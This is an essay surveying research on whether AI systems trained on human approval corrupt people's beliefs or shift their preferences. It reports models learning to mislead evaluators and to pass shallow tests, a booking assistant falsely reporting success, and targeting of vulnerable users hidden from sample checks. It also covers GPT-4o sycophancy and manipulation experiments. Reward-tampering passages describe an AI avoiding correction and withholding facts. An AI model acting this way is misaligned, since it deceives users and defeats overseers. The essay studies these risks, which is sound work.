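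The usual solution is to assume that a given prize is worth the same in every state. Bets then reveal beliefs, since someone who will pay up to 40 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains must think the chance of rain is 0.4. Leonard Savage, whose axioms are the standard foundation for this approach, knew that the assumption was doubtful. He wrote to Robert Aumann that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

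Tsakas illustrates the problem with the example of a man who is paralysed by an illness and may recover within a year. His wife is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 0.9 chance of recovery. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If she values it three times as much, her indifference implies a 0.75 chance of recovery, and if nine times as much, 0.5.

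Mara's ratings have the same problem. After the selected photographs she rated the pond 9, because she believed there was a 0.9 chance of living fish and valued a dead pond at 0. She would also rate it 9 if she knew the chance was 0.1 and valued a dead pond at about 8.9. A developer who sees only the 9 cannot tell whether her belief or her preference changed.

Either set of numbers predicts the same choices, so some theorists have regarded this ambiguity as harmless. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, replies that people often want to know beliefs for reasons other than predicting choices. An investor who asks a property expert about future house prices wants the expert's forecast, and doesn't care whether the expert would buy. The ambiguity is harmless when the goal is only to predict choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse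 Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. A model can match drivers' choices without showing whether they avoid a road because they dislike it or because they wrongly think it is slow. That difference matters to anyone who wants to know whether the drivers would be better off on that road, or whether an AI misled Mara.

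### When people also make mistakes

Rescaling assumes that the person maximises expected utility. If she might also be making mistakes, many more explanations fit her behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour, usually deals with this by assuming that people choose rationally apart from some randomness. Rawat and Rust point out that even this randomness can be interpreted in two ways. Economists attribute it to passing influences that the person can see and the observer cannot, while machine-learning researchers often build in a preference for varied behaviour. Both interpretations give the same formula for the probability of each choice.

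Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that people are rational. They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's biases and errors, including those caused by false beliefs. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.

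This allows some absurd explanations of why the walker leaves her umbrella at home. She may want nothing and act by reflex. She may be perfectly rational and want, at each moment, exactly what she does. She may always choose the option she hates most. Any sensible account of her can also be reversed, so that she wants the opposite of what we thought and is wrong about how to get it whenever we thought she was right.

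Scientists normally discard absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work for explanations of a person's behaviour when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any full explanation has to generate the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than one that generates the behaviour alone. Absurd explanations add almost nothing to that length, while realistic ones add a great deal. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and they seem to affect it more for chocolate than for wine. A realistic explanation would have to include the size of each such effect.

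Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge gaps in their argument. Program length depends on the programming language, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Their claim that realistic explanations are longer is a conjecture supported by examples. But the upside-down explanation doesn't depend on that conjecture, because reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only a few extra symbols. Favoring the simpler explanation therefore can't establish even whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it.

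People nevertheless work out what others want every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share what they call *normative assumptions*, prior ideas about what humans tend to want and what counts as a mistake. These ideas can't come from observed behaviour alone, so developers would have to build them in. The assumptions make the result less alarming because they easily rule out absurd explanations, such as that the walker hates everything she does. They help much less in deciding between plausible ones, such as "she was misled" and "she has come to like it".

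One practical response is to watch people in tasks where their goals are already known, and learn from these how behaviour relates to reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes this approach. If someone plays a game for known prizes, for example, a model can learn what kinds of error she makes and allow for similar errors elsewhere. This works only if she makes the same kinds of error in both settings. It also assumes that she stays the same over time. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier work on inferring rewards from uncertain or error-prone people makes the same assumption. If an AI is changing her beliefs or values, earlier measurements of her errors may no longer apply.

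### What reward learning picks up

Carroll and colleagues let the reward functions in a DR-MDP reflect biases, moods and beliefs as well as preferences, because existing learning methods don't separate them. If someone says they don't want a doughnut and then eats one, such a method may infer that they prefer to give in to temptation. If people rate flattering answers highly, it may infer that they like flattery.

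Carroll and colleagues would rather not count a new belief or a full stomach as a change of reward. But a method can leave such things out only if it can identify them, so in their framework, what counts as a change of reward depends on what state-of-the-art methods can currently identify. Oddly, the same event in Mara's head could then be a change of reward under this year's methods and a change of belief under next year's.

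Even if developers could record Mara's beliefs separately from her rewards, they would still have to make the value judgment that the AI may not earn points by making those beliefs worse. Carroll and colleagues suggest scoring outcomes as she would with correct beliefs, which builds in that judgment but requires knowing her beliefs and values separately. If developers attribute her rating of 9 to a false belief of 0.9, correcting the belief lowers the score to 1, but if they attribute it to a fondness for dead ponds, there is nothing to correct and the score stays at 9.

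Carroll and colleagues consider two ways developers might avoid the problem by finding the person's true reward function, and doubt both. The first is to use a learning method that corrects for people's errors, but this needs an accurate model of the errors. The standard model, in which people make random mistakes and make fewer of them when more is at stake, is wrong, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result rules out learning the errors from behaviour in general. The second is for people to give feedback free of error, which may require an impossible state of mind. The philosopher Roderick Firth, for example, thought that an ideal judge would have to be omniscient. Carroll and colleagues expect the learned function to still differ from the true one, and this difference can look like a change in preferences even when the person's preferences have not changed.

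This is a good argument against expecting to separate beliefs from preferences perfectly, but developers can still correct errors whose causes they know. If they know the AI sent Mara old photographs, they can discount her rating without a complete theory of how she thinks.

### The case for a stable core

The problem would be much easier if basic preferences never changed. An observer could then measure them once and attribute every later change in choices to beliefs or circumstances. The walker's costs would stay at 5 and 5, so she would leave the umbrella at home only if she thought the chance of rain was below a half.

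"De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" ("there is no disputing about tastes"), a 1977 paper by the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker, argues that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and should explain differences in behaviour by prices, incomes and what people have learned. In one of its examples, someone who listens to a lot of music gets more out of each hour and so listens more, but wants musical enjoyment no more than before. The approach is attractive because a change of taste can explain any behaviour after the fact, whereas a claim about prices or knowledge can turn out to be false.

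Dietrich and List distinguish *derived* from *fundamental* preferences, which suggests a different core. In their car example, the buyer's ranking of the SUV and the small car is derived, while how much the buyer values convenience and efficiency is more fundamental. On this view, an observer should look for stability in what Mara values about a pond and expect her ranking of ponds to vary.

An observer can make almost any evidence fit a core that never changes, for instance by saying that Mara valued rest all along. A more practical objection is that assuming such a core doesn't change the AI's incentive. Stigler and Becker might say that months of dark pools had taught Mara to get more enjoyment from still water, while her taste for enjoyment stayed the same. But she would still give the dead pond 8.2 instead of 1, and accurate information about the fish would still not lower her rating,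 so the AI would gain just as much from this "learning" as from a change of taste. A developer who assumed fixed preferences would also mistakenly attribute her high rating to a false belief and keep sending her corrections that had no effect.

It is reasonable to assume that a person's preferences stay stable over an afternoon, for outcomes the AI hasn't discussed with her, but this is a poor assumption over months with an assistant that talks to her about what matters in life.

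### Asking about beliefs and values separately

A developer could ask Mara how likely she thinks it is that the fish are alive. Her answer, 0.9 or 0.1, would settle which explanation of her 9 is right. To learn her values, the developer would need a separate question that removes the uncertainty, such as whether she would choose the lawn or a pond she knows is dead. Her choice would reveal the preference shift because it doesn't depend on her beliefs about the fish. Edi Karni and other decision theorists have proposed similar questions, which ask people what they would choose if the states had certain stated probabilities.

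People may not know what they would choose in a hypothetical situation. Their choices also depend on what they believe about the outcomes. If the AI has persuaded Mara that dead ponds don't smell, she might choose a dead pond over a lawn even though her values haven't changed. A developer would have to describe the outcomes in enough detail to rule this out, and there is no limit to the details that might matter.

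People may also report beliefs carelessly or say what they wish were true. Experimenters often pay for accurate answers to prevent this, but such a payment is a kind of bet, so it brings back the problem of the paralysed man's wife. The same problem arises when supporters of two political parties bet on the next election. A gap between their bets may reflect different beliefs or how much each would enjoy the money if their side won.

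Tsakas solves this by asking about something else, which he calls a *proxy*. Suppose the husband has an even chance of receiving a new drug or a placebo, and neither he nor his wife knows which. A researcher asks her to bet on which it was, first supposing that he recovers and then supposing that he doesn't. Under each supposition his health is fixed, so a dollar is worth the same to her whichever he received, and her bets reveal her beliefs about the treatment.

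Suppose she thinks there is a 0.2 chance that he had the placebo if he recovers, and a 0.6 chance if he doesn't. Her overall chance of recovery, *x*, must then satisfy

0.2 × x + 0.6 × (1 − x) = 0.5

so *x* is 0.25. The chance that he had the placebo and recovers is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, out of a total chance of 0.5 that he had the placebo. She therefore gives him a 0.1 chance of recovering on the placebo, which is what she would believe if there were no trial.

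For Mara, the proxy could be a diver who reports living fish but may never have looked, like the doctor in Tsakas's example who may be a charlatan. The method replaces the false assumption that she doesn't care about the fish with one that is much easier to accept, that she doesn't care whether the diver looked once she knows whether the fish are alive. This assumption would fail if, say, she were paying the diver and resented being cheated. The basic version of the method also requires her to reason by the rules of probability, though Tsakas suggests that extra data could correct for systematic departures from them.

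Knowing someone's beliefs exactly may not be enough to recover their values. Lang and Forré show that even when an evaluator's beliefs are fully known, their feedback can be consistent with several return functions, as in the CUDA example.

### Checking predictions against outcomes

Another approach is to compare what a person expects with what happens. Suppose Mara inspects a hundred ponds the AI has restored and gives each a 0.9 chance of containing living fish. If someone with a net finds them in only ten, her beliefs are badly wrong. If her predictions are accurate and she is still pleased with dead ponds, false beliefs cannot explain her approval.

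This test requires many similar cases. A single dead pond is very little evidence, because some ponds will die even if a 0.9 chance of survival is accurate. Someone also has to be able to observe the outcome, and feedback is most likely to mislead where outcomes are hard to observe. Some judgments have no outcome to check, such as whether a forest would have been better off under a plan that the council rejected. An error alone doesn't establish belief corruption, since Mara might have been just as wrong without the AI. Showing that the AI made her beliefs worse requires predictions she made before using it, or predictions from similar people who never used it.

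Mara's accurate predictions also don't establish whether the AI changed her values. They show that she knows the ponds are dead, but she may have liked dead ponds before the AI arrived. To find out, a developer again needs a record of what she thought beforehand.

### Showing the person the facts

The most direct test is to tell Mara the truth and see whether her verdict changes, as it would if she had only been misled. If it stays the same, she may simply not believe the correction, so the developer should ask her again how likely she thinks it is that the fish are alive. If she still says 0.9, she hasn't accepted the correction, and the developer has learned nothing about her values from the test.

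A changed verdict is also ambiguous, because people change their answers for no apparent reason. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three of the five sessions, answers to the same question changed about 6 to 20% of the time, even though the patient descriptions stayed the same and nobody was trying to persuade the participants. Answers changed more often when the considerations on each side were closely balanced.

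Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over time, considering fewer features of the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues argue that only the first kind of change might be a reason to update an AI's model of someone's values, and that choices alone are a poor guide to how and why people change. A test that shows people the facts therefore needs a comparison group that answers the same question twice without new information. If 30 in 100 people reverse their verdict after a correction, and 15 in 100 do so without one, only about half of the reversals after a correction are due to it.

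Telling people the facts can also do more than inform them. A correction might draw Mara's attention back to the fish, embarrass her, or make her think that the developer wants a lower score. Any of these could lower her rating even if she had never been wrong about the pond. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which some participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument for one of the answers, and others in which the order of the questions changed how people described their values. Someone also has to choose which facts to show, and an AI that chose them could steer the verdict by the same means as before, so the correction has to come from somebody with no interest in the rating.

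## What studies of recommender systems and language models have measured

Beliefs are hard to tell apart from preferences, but researchers who simulate users avoid this problem because they specify both themselves. The early studies of influence by recommender systems used simulated users.

### Simulated users of recommender systems

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, simulated a system that recommends content and learns to predict what each user will click. Training scored each prediction separately, so it gave the system no incentive to change users now to make later predictions easier. In some runs, an outer layer of training ran several copies side by side and repeatedly replaced the weaker copies with the stronger ones. A copy did better if its users had become easier to predict. Systems trained with the outer layer predicted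 clicks more accurately but also changed their users' interests more. A developer who rewards only the next click can therefore bring back a long-term incentive when choosing which version of a system to keep.

Two later simulations explicitly rewarded recommenders for long-term engagement. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes change with what they see. Recommenders trained with reinforcement learning moved these users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. The researchers also showed that a model trained only on records of past interactions could estimate such shifts before anyone deployed a new recommender. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a feed of political posts. A simple learning algorithm learned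 to polarise users with its early recommendations, which made its later ones succeed more reliably, and Bob's AI recovers its early losses in the same way.

These simulations show that a learning system will change its users if it can and if doing so increases its reward. They can't show how much a real platform could change its users, because the researchers chose how readily simulated users' tastes respond to what they see. "Preference" in these models also means little more than a tendency to engage with certain items. A real person who starts clicking on partisan posts may have changed what they want, or may have come to believe that the other party is dangerous.

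In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent less time on the platforms and saw different content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. This is evidence against large, fast effects of ranking on attitudes. It is weaker evidence against slow effects, since most of these users had already spent years with ranked feeds, and switching to a chronological feed may not undo the effects of those years.

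### Language models trained on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured belief corruption in real people. They trained language models with RLHF to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to decide whether each output was correct. After the training, evaluators approved more outputs, but the outputs were not correct more often. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task. Although nobody had instructed the models to mislead anyone, they had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that still passed the few tests an evaluator would think to run.

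The evaluators only had to judge whether an answer was right, so a change in their values is unlikely to explain the result. The outputs also had correct answers to check against, so this is deceptive inflation in Lang and colleagues' sense, observed outside a worked example. The size of the effect probably depends on the time limit, since evaluators with an hour might have caught more errors. But people who rate chatbot answers for a living, or press a feedback button after reading one, don't usually spend an hour on each answer.

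Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on the reactions of users simulated by other language models. In one setting, a booking assistant learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. In another, an emotional support chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in users who wanted encouragement. In some runs, only 2% of the simulated users responded well to such treatment. The model learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else, so a developer checking a random sample of conversations could easily have missed the harmful behaviour.

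Later work gives reason to be careful with results from simulated people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with real people about statements such as "Social media are making people stupid". The participants rated their agreement after every message. The researchers then had language models play the participants, and had another model score how human each sequence of ratings looked, from 0 to 100. Real people's ratings scored 80, and those of ordinary simulated people scored about 65. Simulated people with an explicit network of linked beliefs, updated after each message by the rules of probability, scored 81.

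A crude persuader also swayed the ordinary simulated people too easily, and changing the simulator changed which AI looked most persuasive. The figures for human likeness need some caution too, since a language model did the scoring. For Williams and colleagues' experiment, this implies that the incentive is real wherever some users reward being misled or indulged, but the simulation can't establish how many real users do.

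### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a training change of this kind on 25 April 2025, in an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

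OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company thought that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its standard evaluations had looked good, and users who received the update in a trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

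OpenAI relied on users' approval twice, as a reward signal in training and in the trial it used to decide whether to release the update. An update that pleases people by agreeing with them will do well in both. Still, OpenAI did not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, and its account includes no measurements of what users came to believe or want. Someone whose bad business plan GPT-4o praised may have come to believe the plan was good, or may have enjoyed the praise without taking it seriously.

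### Distorted judgment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for effects on users in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations. A small model discarded those with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a fairly loose standard for a four-level scale, because it counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreement.

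The ratings mostly measure *potential*, meaning whether a conversation could have distorted the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The researchers also looked for signs that this had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

| What might be distorted | Example of a severe case | Severe potential, share of conversations | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
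| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | The user leaves moral judgments to the AI | at least 0.01%, below the rate for beliefs | none found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions | at least 0.01%, below the rate for beliefs | 0.018% |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some form of distortion, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use.

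In conversations where users' beliefs were at risk, the AI usually endorsed something the user already suspected and rarely invented a claim. Some users took glitches, coincidences and social media posts as evidence that people were following them, and the AI answered with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Most of these conversations escalated, with each confirmation becoming the basis for a larger claim. Some users later ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Whether this is belief corruption depends on what these users would have believed without the AI, which a transcript can't show. The escalation suggests that the AI contributed to their beliefs, but a person convinced of being followed might have found confirmation elsewhere.

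The figures on value judgments measure delegation of judgment, which can happen without a preference shift. A user who repeatedly asks whether their partner is "toxic" and accepts the answer may care about the same things in a partner as before. The absence of confirmed cases is also weak evidence that preferences have not shifted. The method relies on users showing, within the same conversation, that they recognise a judgment was not their own, so it would miss a complete preference shift.

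Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was also above average where there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief. A person who hasn't discovered the error has no reason to mark the AI down for it. Approval was well below average where there were signs that users had made value judgments or taken actions that weren't their own, probably because those signs often included regret.

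The ratings are direct evidence that users of a deployed assistant sometimes approve of being misled. However, each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who want reassurance may also give higher ratings in general. The same pattern appeared in every subject area, so the topic of conversation is less likely to explain it.

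The prevalence of distortion potential in the rated conversations rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but the increase was gradual, and the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. For example, as models make fewer simple mistakes, people complain about them less, and personal conversations make up a larger share of the rated conversations.

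User approval doesn't automatically become an incentive for the AI, because developers can train on something else. To test this, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited a distorting reply and sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers picked the best reply from increasingly large sets. Stronger selection made little difference to how common distorting replies were. The reward model did not favour them, as users appeared to, but it did not discourage them either. The prompts were artificial, so the result can't be used to estimate how often Claude distorts anyone's judgment.

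### Experiments that try to change people's minds

Some researchers run experiments because transcripts have no comparison group. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They define harmful manipulation mainly as influence that deliberately gets around a person's reasoning. Participants gave a score from 0 to 100 for their view of a public policy, their split of money between two investment funds, or their choice between two food supplements.

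A third of the participants then read cards with one-sided arguments. The rest talked with Gemini for at least five exchanges. In one version, Gemini had a hidden goal of moving the person in a given direction, with instructions not to invent facts or deceive. In the other, it also had instructions to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt. Everyone then gave a new score and had a chance to act on it, for example by donating part of their bonus to a campaign group.

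The table gives shares calculated from the study's counts. The rows on changing sides cover only people who started on the side that the cards or Gemini argued against.

| Outcome | Cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini with a hidden goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides on an investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides on a supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
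| Gave money to a campaign | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Put bonus money into the investment | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Gave up bonus money for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Talking to Gemini changed many more minds about policies and investments than the cards did. The effects on what people did with their money were smaller, and only the one for investments was statistically reliable. More people also signed a petition after talking to Gemini, 39 or 40% compared with 34% after the cards. In the health experiments, participants found Gemini repetitive, and the version without manipulative tactics did no better than the cards at getting people to change sides. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US on most measures, so a test in one country does not reliably predict results in another.

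In the policy conversations, instructing Gemini to use manipulative tactics made no reliable difference to how many people it persuaded about policies, although another language model found such tactics in 30% of its replies with those instructions and 9% without them. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while blaming other groups and casting doubt on people's sources of information were associated with more. These are correlations within conversations, and the researchers did not correct for the number they tested, so they are hypotheses for later experiments. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, similarly found that an AI with a hidden harmful objective was nearly as effective without explicit psychological strategies as with them.

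Akbulut and colleagues include changes of preference in what they call belief change. Their investment question comes closest to measuring belief alone, because it asked which split would earn the most over five years. The supplement question mixes belief and preference. One sleeping tablet works within 20 minutes for 90% of users but leaves 30% of them groggy the next morning, while the other acts slowly with few side effects. Someone who switches to the fast tablet may have come to think grogginess is less likely or to mind it less.

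The experiment also could not show that anyone's beliefs became less accurate. The funds and supplements were invented, so there was no fact about which was better, and some of the people who changed sides may have heard a good argument. The experiment measures how persuasive Gemini can be when its instructions give it a goal. Wen and Williams and their colleagues studied whether training on human feedback would lead a model to adopt such a goal.

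### Detecting manipulation and predicting belief change

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether manipulative language is a good guide to its effects, which would let developers scan conversations for it without surveying users. The study's dataset, PUPPET, was drawn from 1,035 people in the US and the UK. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and discussed it with GPT-4o. The model had a hidden harmful aim in some conversations, such as encouraging unnecessary spending, a hidden benign aim in others, such as pointing out cheaper options, and no hidden aim in the rest. In half of the conditions, it also had the participant's personal profile. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when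 the risk is high.

The researchers then applied four published methods of detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, which gave nine scores per conversation. Only one score, a general rating of persuasiveness, was reliably related to how far people's ratings moved. Its correlation was 0.14, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The other eight correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04. Shen and colleagues point out that the detectors may still be useful for recognising tactics, because a manipulative message can fail and a subtle one can succeed undetected. GPT-4o both conducted the conversations and scored them, and a different model might have scored them better.

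Asking language models directly how far a person's rating would move worked somewhat better. Four models' predictions had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the real changes, but GPT-4o's typical error was about 20 points, compared with about 22 for always guessing the average change. GPT-4o underestimated the average change of 3.3 points, predicting 2.0, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 overestimated it, predicting 5.5 and 6.1. Shen and colleagues nonetheless conclude that models systematically underestimate how much people's beliefs shift.

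That average is small compared with the spread of individual changes, which had a standard deviation of about 22 points. Many people barely moved, and some moved a long way in one direction or the other. Moore and colleagues found something similar when they tracked people message by message. Of 84 participants whose ratings they grouped by pattern, 44 hardly changed, while the other 40 moved a lot early in the conversation and then drifted part of the way back. An average over both groups doesn't represent either one, and a developer who looked only at the average could overlook a minority whom an AI affects strongly.

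### Answers that change without an AI

The reversed answers in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues suggest that some of this movement would have happened anyway. The researchers also fitted a simple model of how each person weighed the patients' features in each session. Models from two sessions agreed slightly less often as the gap between the sessions grew, although the study lasted at most about two weeks. For 153 of the 404 participants, both the answers and the fitted models were less stable than the typical participant's.

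This instability affects AI models trained on such answers. When the researchers trained a separate model on each person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. In three of four tests, predictions for the least stable group also got worse as more questions separated them from the training data. A developer who compared these people's choices before and after two weeks of using an AI assistant could easily have mistaken this instability for a change in values caused by the assistant.

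Moore and colleagues controlled for such instability with a comparison group that rated a statement but discussed an unrelated topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats. The ratings of people who discussed the statement itself moved significantly more in GPT-5's direction, so instability alone can't explain GPT-5's effect. The ratings still can't show whether beliefs or preferences changed.

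### How long the effects last

Most of these studies measured people within a single session. Shen and colleagues note that their design can't capture manipulation that may build up over repeated conversations and a growing relationship with the AI. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow users over time. But the models of preference change, such as the one in which Mara comes to like a dead pond, assume months of influence. The experiment on chatbots and moral values described earlier found lasting changes, but its measures mixed beliefs with values. Researchers have therefore measured short-term changes in beliefs and choices much better than lasting changes in basic preferences.

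The best-known lasting effect on beliefs came from an AI meant to correct them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss their evidence for it with a chatbot. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) later showed that the same kind of conversation can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. A developer who measured only the size of the change in belief could not tell the two experiments apart.

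## Removing the incentive, and why a ban on changing beliefs would stop an AI informing people

Developers may not need to detect harmful influence if they can train an AI on an objective where it cannot score higher by changing someone's beliefs or preferences. Most proposals of this kind rely on causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what affects what. Some remove the incentive to change preferences but leave the incentive to change beliefs, and others do the reverse.

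### Finding an incentive in a diagram

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. A square is a decision the AI makes, a diamond is the score it maximises, and a circle is anything else that matters. An arrow from one node to another means that the first can affect the second, but an arrow into a decision instead means that the AI knows the first node's value when it decides. The arrows cannot form a loop, so something that changes over time, such as Mara's opinion of still water, needs a separate node for each moment.

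Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use a simple test for an instrumental control incentive. A diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive over a variable exactly when one can follow the arrows from the decision, through the variable, to the score. Mara's pond has at least three such paths:

action → pond → look of the water → Mara's belief → rating

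action → photographs → Mara's belief → rating

action → dark pools → Mara's preferences → rating

The pond, her belief and her preferences each lie on a path, so the AI may have an incentive to control any of them. The weather is not on a path, since the AI cannot affect it. If the AI makes several decisions, one can apply the test to each in turn, with an assumption about how the AI will act afterwards.

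An arrow means that one thing can depend on another, though in a particular case it might not. If nothing could change how Mara feels about still water, the diagram would still show the third path, but the AI would gain nothing from it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a diagram can establish that an incentive is absent but never that one is present. Even a finding of absence depends on which arrows were left out. For example, leaving out the arrow from the AI's action to Mara's preferences assumes that the AI cannot change them.

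The remedies below leave the AI able to affect Mara, but they change what counts towards its score so that neither her beliefs nor her preferences affect the score.

### Judging the future by the current reward function

Everitt and Hutter's paper is about AIs that raise their score by interfering with the scoring. In its main example, an AI on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The developers want diamonds, but the program that computes the reward at first rewards rocks. A user on the grid will correct the program if the AI visits her. Two tiles let the AI switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between +1 and −1. An ordinary reinforcement learner sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

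One remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, is for the AI to judge all future states by the reward function it has now. If R_t is the reward function in force at time *t*, the AI at time *k* maximises

Σ R_k(state at time t), instead of Σ R_t(state at time t)

The AI then gains nothing by switching the tiles, judged by its present reward function. But its behaviour still depends on whether it expects that function to change. If it does, it has a reason to protect the present function, because its later actions will follow whichever function it has at the time. On the grid, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though it will always follow its present function, it has no reason to avoid her, and it collects diamonds after she corrects it. An AI that plans this way may waste effort, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area and later pushing them out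 again.

For Mara, this is the initial reward objective described earlier, and the months of dark pools would earn the AI 1 instead of 8.2. As in the cooking game, the AI can still gain by changing her tastes if they affect what she does, such as whether she feeds the fish. Everitt and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through what the AI does. This is roughly true when the reward function is a computer program, but not when it is a person's preferences, because people act on their preferences.

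An AI that expects its reward function to change can also acquire a new incentive to influence beliefs. Suppose its current function rewards living fish, and it predicts that Mara will cancel the order if she learns that the fish are invasive. It gains by keeping that fact from her. Its action affects her belief, which affects her next instruction, which affects its own later actions and therefore the pond.

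Freezing Mara's preferences also does nothing about false information. Developers have to apply the frozen preferences to some description of the pond. If they use Mara's beliefs about it, the selected photographs still earn 9.

### Misleading information about the outcome

Everitt and colleagues treat false input to a reward function as a separate problem. In a second grid, the reward depends on how many diamonds the camera shows in the goal area, and the AI can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. If the AI needs the same camera to find its way, covering the lens also makes it harder to navigate. That drawback disappears when the AI and the reward function have separate sources of information. Mara and her AI also have separate sources, so the AI can mislead her without losing track of the pond.

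A reward function that depends on the whole history of the AI's actions and observations can solve the problem in principle. If some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task, a function exists that rewards the AI only while it acts that way. But a developer who could write such a function could usually program the behaviour directly.

Bill Hibbard (2012) made a more useful proposal, which is to apply the reward function to the AI's own beliefs about the world. The AI that selected the photographs knows they are old. It estimates a 0.1 chance of living fish, so it would receive a reward of 1 for the pond however impressed Mara was. Her belief would no longer affect the AI's score.

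This requires developers to be able to read the AI's beliefs. If the reward function misreads them in some states, the AI can gain by entering those states. Further training can also change how the AI represents its beliefs. If a pattern that used to mean "probably alive" comes to mean "probably dead", a reward function fitted to the old meaning will reward the wrong thing. The AI must also sometimes be able to find out whether the fish are alive, or its beliefs will contain nothing about them to reward. Everitt and colleagues offer this as a design principle and leave it to experiments to establish whether developers can build it.

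### Learning directly from the person

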